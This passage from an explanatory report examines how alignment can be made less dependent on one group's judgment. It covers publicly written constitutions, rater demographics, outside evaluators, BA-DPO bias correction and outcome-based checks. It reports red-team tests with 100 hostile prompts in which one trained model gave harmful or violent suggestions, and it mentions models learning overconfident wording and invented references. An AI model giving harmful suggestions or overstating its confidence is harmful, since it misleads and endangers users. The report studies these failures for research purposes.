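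Of 51 people who compared the two constitutions, 41 preferred GCAI's for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and saw little difference between the two sets. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole, so a developer can't learn what they think of it by polling them on each principle.

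The researchers then trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on each constitution. Both versions scored about 62% on a knowledge test and had similar bias scores. But when given 100 hostile prompts, the researchers labelled 37% of the ICAI model's answers as containing harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 11% of the GCAI model's.

However, the researchers who designed GCAI assigned these labels themselves, because they thought it wrong to expose survey participants to the material. Two people labelled a sample of 32 answers to settle the categories, and a single researcher labelled each of the others. If the researchers knew which model had written an answer, their expectations could have affected the result. Even if they didn't know, their idea of harm may have influenced both the method and the test.

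Models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family wrote the principles for both constitutions, so the two texts are no more independent in authorship than Kelly and Avizienis's three specifications were.

### Different raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' ratings to test whether changing the raters changes the model. The ratings came from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

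The groups judged the same answers differently. Men rated them 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups and repeated the experiment on seven base models.

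The differences carried over into the trained models, but they were modest. Models trained on ratings from liberal participants scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness or toxicity than models trained on ratings from conservative participants. Similar comparisons favored ratings from white over Black participants by 4.7 points and from female over male participants by 3.4 points. "Better" here depends on how the researchers scored those qualities. A group that already finds most answers considerate also provides less feedback that would change the model.

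How the researchers combined ratings also mattered. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority verdict. This supports keeping lone objections in the data, but each answer had about three raters, so keeping every rating also produced more training examples, which may explain part of the gain.

A person's demographic group was a weak predictor of their judgment. Agreement about toxicity within the groups was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Recruiting more members of a group also doesn't guarantee it more influence. In Lai and colleagues' ghost-annotator study, the largest group was the one whose judgments were least often close to the models'.

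Raters with different views can teach a model those views only if the available answers let them express them. If all four answers to a question about marriage put individual choice first, a rater who puts family duty first has no answer that reflects that view. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper on the Community Alignment dataset, found that the answers models normally produce are too alike for models to learn people's varied preferences from them. Deliberately generating answers that differed from one another made this learning easier. Ali and colleagues took all their answers from a single model, which may have kept the differences between their trained models small.

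A developer could test red-teamers in much the same way, by training one copy of a model on each of two groups' attacks and testing each copy on the failures the other group had found. If training made neither copy more resistant to the other group's attacks, the groups would be finding different faults.

### Evaluators from other institutions

According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to embedding evaluators from outside organisations, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. Such evaluators could make the decision about whether a finished model is acceptable independent of the people who write the principles.

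Outside evaluators may have less to lose than employees from reporting a bad result, but having more independent interests doesn't make their judgment independent. An evaluator who used to work at a large AI company, and who reads the same research and worries about the same dangers as the staff, is likely to test for the same things they do. By Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning, keeping the two organisations apart would not change this.

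Evaluators who work inside a company can see unreleased models and internal records, which helps them find faults that outsiders would miss. But they also hear the staff explain which results matter and which have harmless causes, and this can influence their judgment. To limit this, evaluators could write their own list of likely failures before they see the company's tests.

The best choice of evaluator depends on the kind of fault being looked for. Few people can judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon, so some of those evaluators may have to come from the developer's professional circle. A hospice nurse may notice more problems with advice to a grieving widow than another AI researcher would. Developers could give staff and outsiders the same transcripts, some with planted faults, and count how many of those faults both groups miss.

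### Correcting a shared bias by calculation

A developer that knows about a bias can try to remove it without replacing the raters. Ferrara and colleagues' method, BA-DPO, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of rated answers without a separate reward model.

For each pair, DPO measures how far training has raised the model's probability of writing the preferred answer compared with the rejected one. It treats this lead, u, like the difference between two reward-model scores and adjusts the model to make the rater's choice more probable. BA-DPO adds a bias term:

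P(rater k makes this choice) = 1/(1 + e^−(u + θ_k·d)).

The method works as follows:

1. The developer declares an attribute that a program can detect, such as having at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer.
2. The program sets d to 1 if only the preferred answer has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected answer has it, and 0 otherwise.
3. Training adjusts the model and each rater's bias, θ_k, together until they fit the votes as well as possible.

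If a rater's bias towards long answers is 1 and u is 0, a vote for the longer answer changes the model about half as much as an ordinary vote, because bias explains part of the choice. A vote for the shorter answer changes it about one and a half times as much, because the rater chose it in spite of the bias.

The votes alone cannot determine the part of the bias that all raters share, so it has to be set another way. By default, Ferrara and colleagues start every θ_k at zero, and the trained model roughly keeps the starting model's rate of the attribute. The developer can instead set a target, such as using men's and women's names equally often. The researchers call this a normative decision that cannot be made from the ratings. They also suggest estimating the shared bias from a few raters known to be unbiased, but someone would first have to identify those raters.

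The default has a weakness when the starting model already has the shared bias. In these experiments, the researchers trained each starting model on the answers most raters had chosen. If the raters liked long answers, the starting model may already have been too wordy, and BA-DPO would use its usual length as the standard.

The researchers tested the method on artificial votes with planted biases towards answers signed with certain names, and on real votes from the MultiPref dataset. The table gives results for their smallest model. The ranges cover two versions of BA-DPO, one that estimates a single bias for all raters and one that also estimates how individual raters differ.

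| Measure | Starting model | After DPO | After BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of signing with a woman's name | 50% | 96% | 54–55% |
| Probability of signing with a name associated with Black Americans | 52% | 99% | 60–61% |
| Average answer length, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 289 | 385 | 335–341 |

Across two models, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift towards the planted names and about half of the added length. There is no correct figure for length, but after BA-DPO the small model was no longer noticeably better at predicting raters' choices when answers differed in length than when they did not. This suggests that it had stopped treating length itself as a merit.

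Group-DRO, a method designed for disagreement between groups of raters, removed only 4% to 18% of the shift towards the planted names. It gives some groups more weight than others, which does little about a bias that most of them share, so a developer could represent every group fairly and still train the bias into the model.

BA-DPO corrects only the biases that the developer declares. When the artificial raters had two biases and the researchers declared one, the other stayed in the model. Correcting one attribute can also strengthen another. An older method for reducing length, used at its published strength, cut answers to an average of 138 tokens but raised the share with visible formatting to 70%, higher than under ordinary DPO.

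A developer who has read Hosking and colleagues' study could declare confident wording as an attribute and write a program to detect it. BA-DPO can therefore help once somebody has recognised a shared bias, but not with invented references that nobody has thought to check.

### Checks that do not rely on approval

Some tests don't depend on what people prefer. A program can run code, check a sum or look up whether a cited article exists, and a mechanic can look under the car. Comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it is right would have exposed the overconfident diagnosis of the rattle, and the same comparison could serve as a training signal. It would penalise overconfidence even if every other signal rewarded it.

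Tests with fixed answers cover only part of a model's behaviour. Bell and colleagues' two models scored almost the same on such tests, but the researchers found harmful suggestions more than three times as often in one model's output as in the other's. A developer that relied on those tests alone would have considered the models equally good.

Measuring what happens to users covers more cases. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they intended to repair a relationship, and a longer study could find out whether they did. It could also test the raters' prediction about comforting replies by checking whether widows who received only comfort were worse off three months later.

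People still have to decide what counts as worse off. In the earlier example of the young woman in Jakarta, researchers could find out whether she married, how content she was and whether she still spoke to her parents. None of these measurements would settle how much her independence should count against her family's wishes. Training on only one of them would build in a value assumption.

### What greater independence costs

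Independent signals will sometimes conflict, and someone has to choose between them. Participants in Ali and colleagues' study rated the same answer differently in about 85% of cases. Huang and colleagues added each public principle separately and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. As a result, a model that had learned from Anthropic's helpfulness ratings settled some value questions.

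Bringing in different people can also mean accepting less expertise. Suppose that a doctor misses 5% of the errors in medical answers, a crowdworker misses 40%, and an error is corrected if either reviewer catches it. If their misses are independent, a doctor and a crowdworker together miss 2% of errors. Two doctors would miss 0.25% if their misses were independent, but 5% if their training made them miss the same errors. The mixed pair misses fewer errors than two doctors only if the second doctor misses more than 40% of the errors that the first one missed. A developer can measure that share before deciding whom to hire, by giving doctors answers with planted errors.

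In every project described here, the developer or the researchers also decided whom to ask and what to ask them. Huang and colleagues chose the American public partly because several of them lived in the United States. OpenAI chose the questions and reviewed the proposals. Selecting participants at random limits a developer's influence over which individuals take part, but the developer still chooses the population. If its staff see nothing controversial in telling a young woman to ignore her parents, they may never show that answer to anyone who would object.
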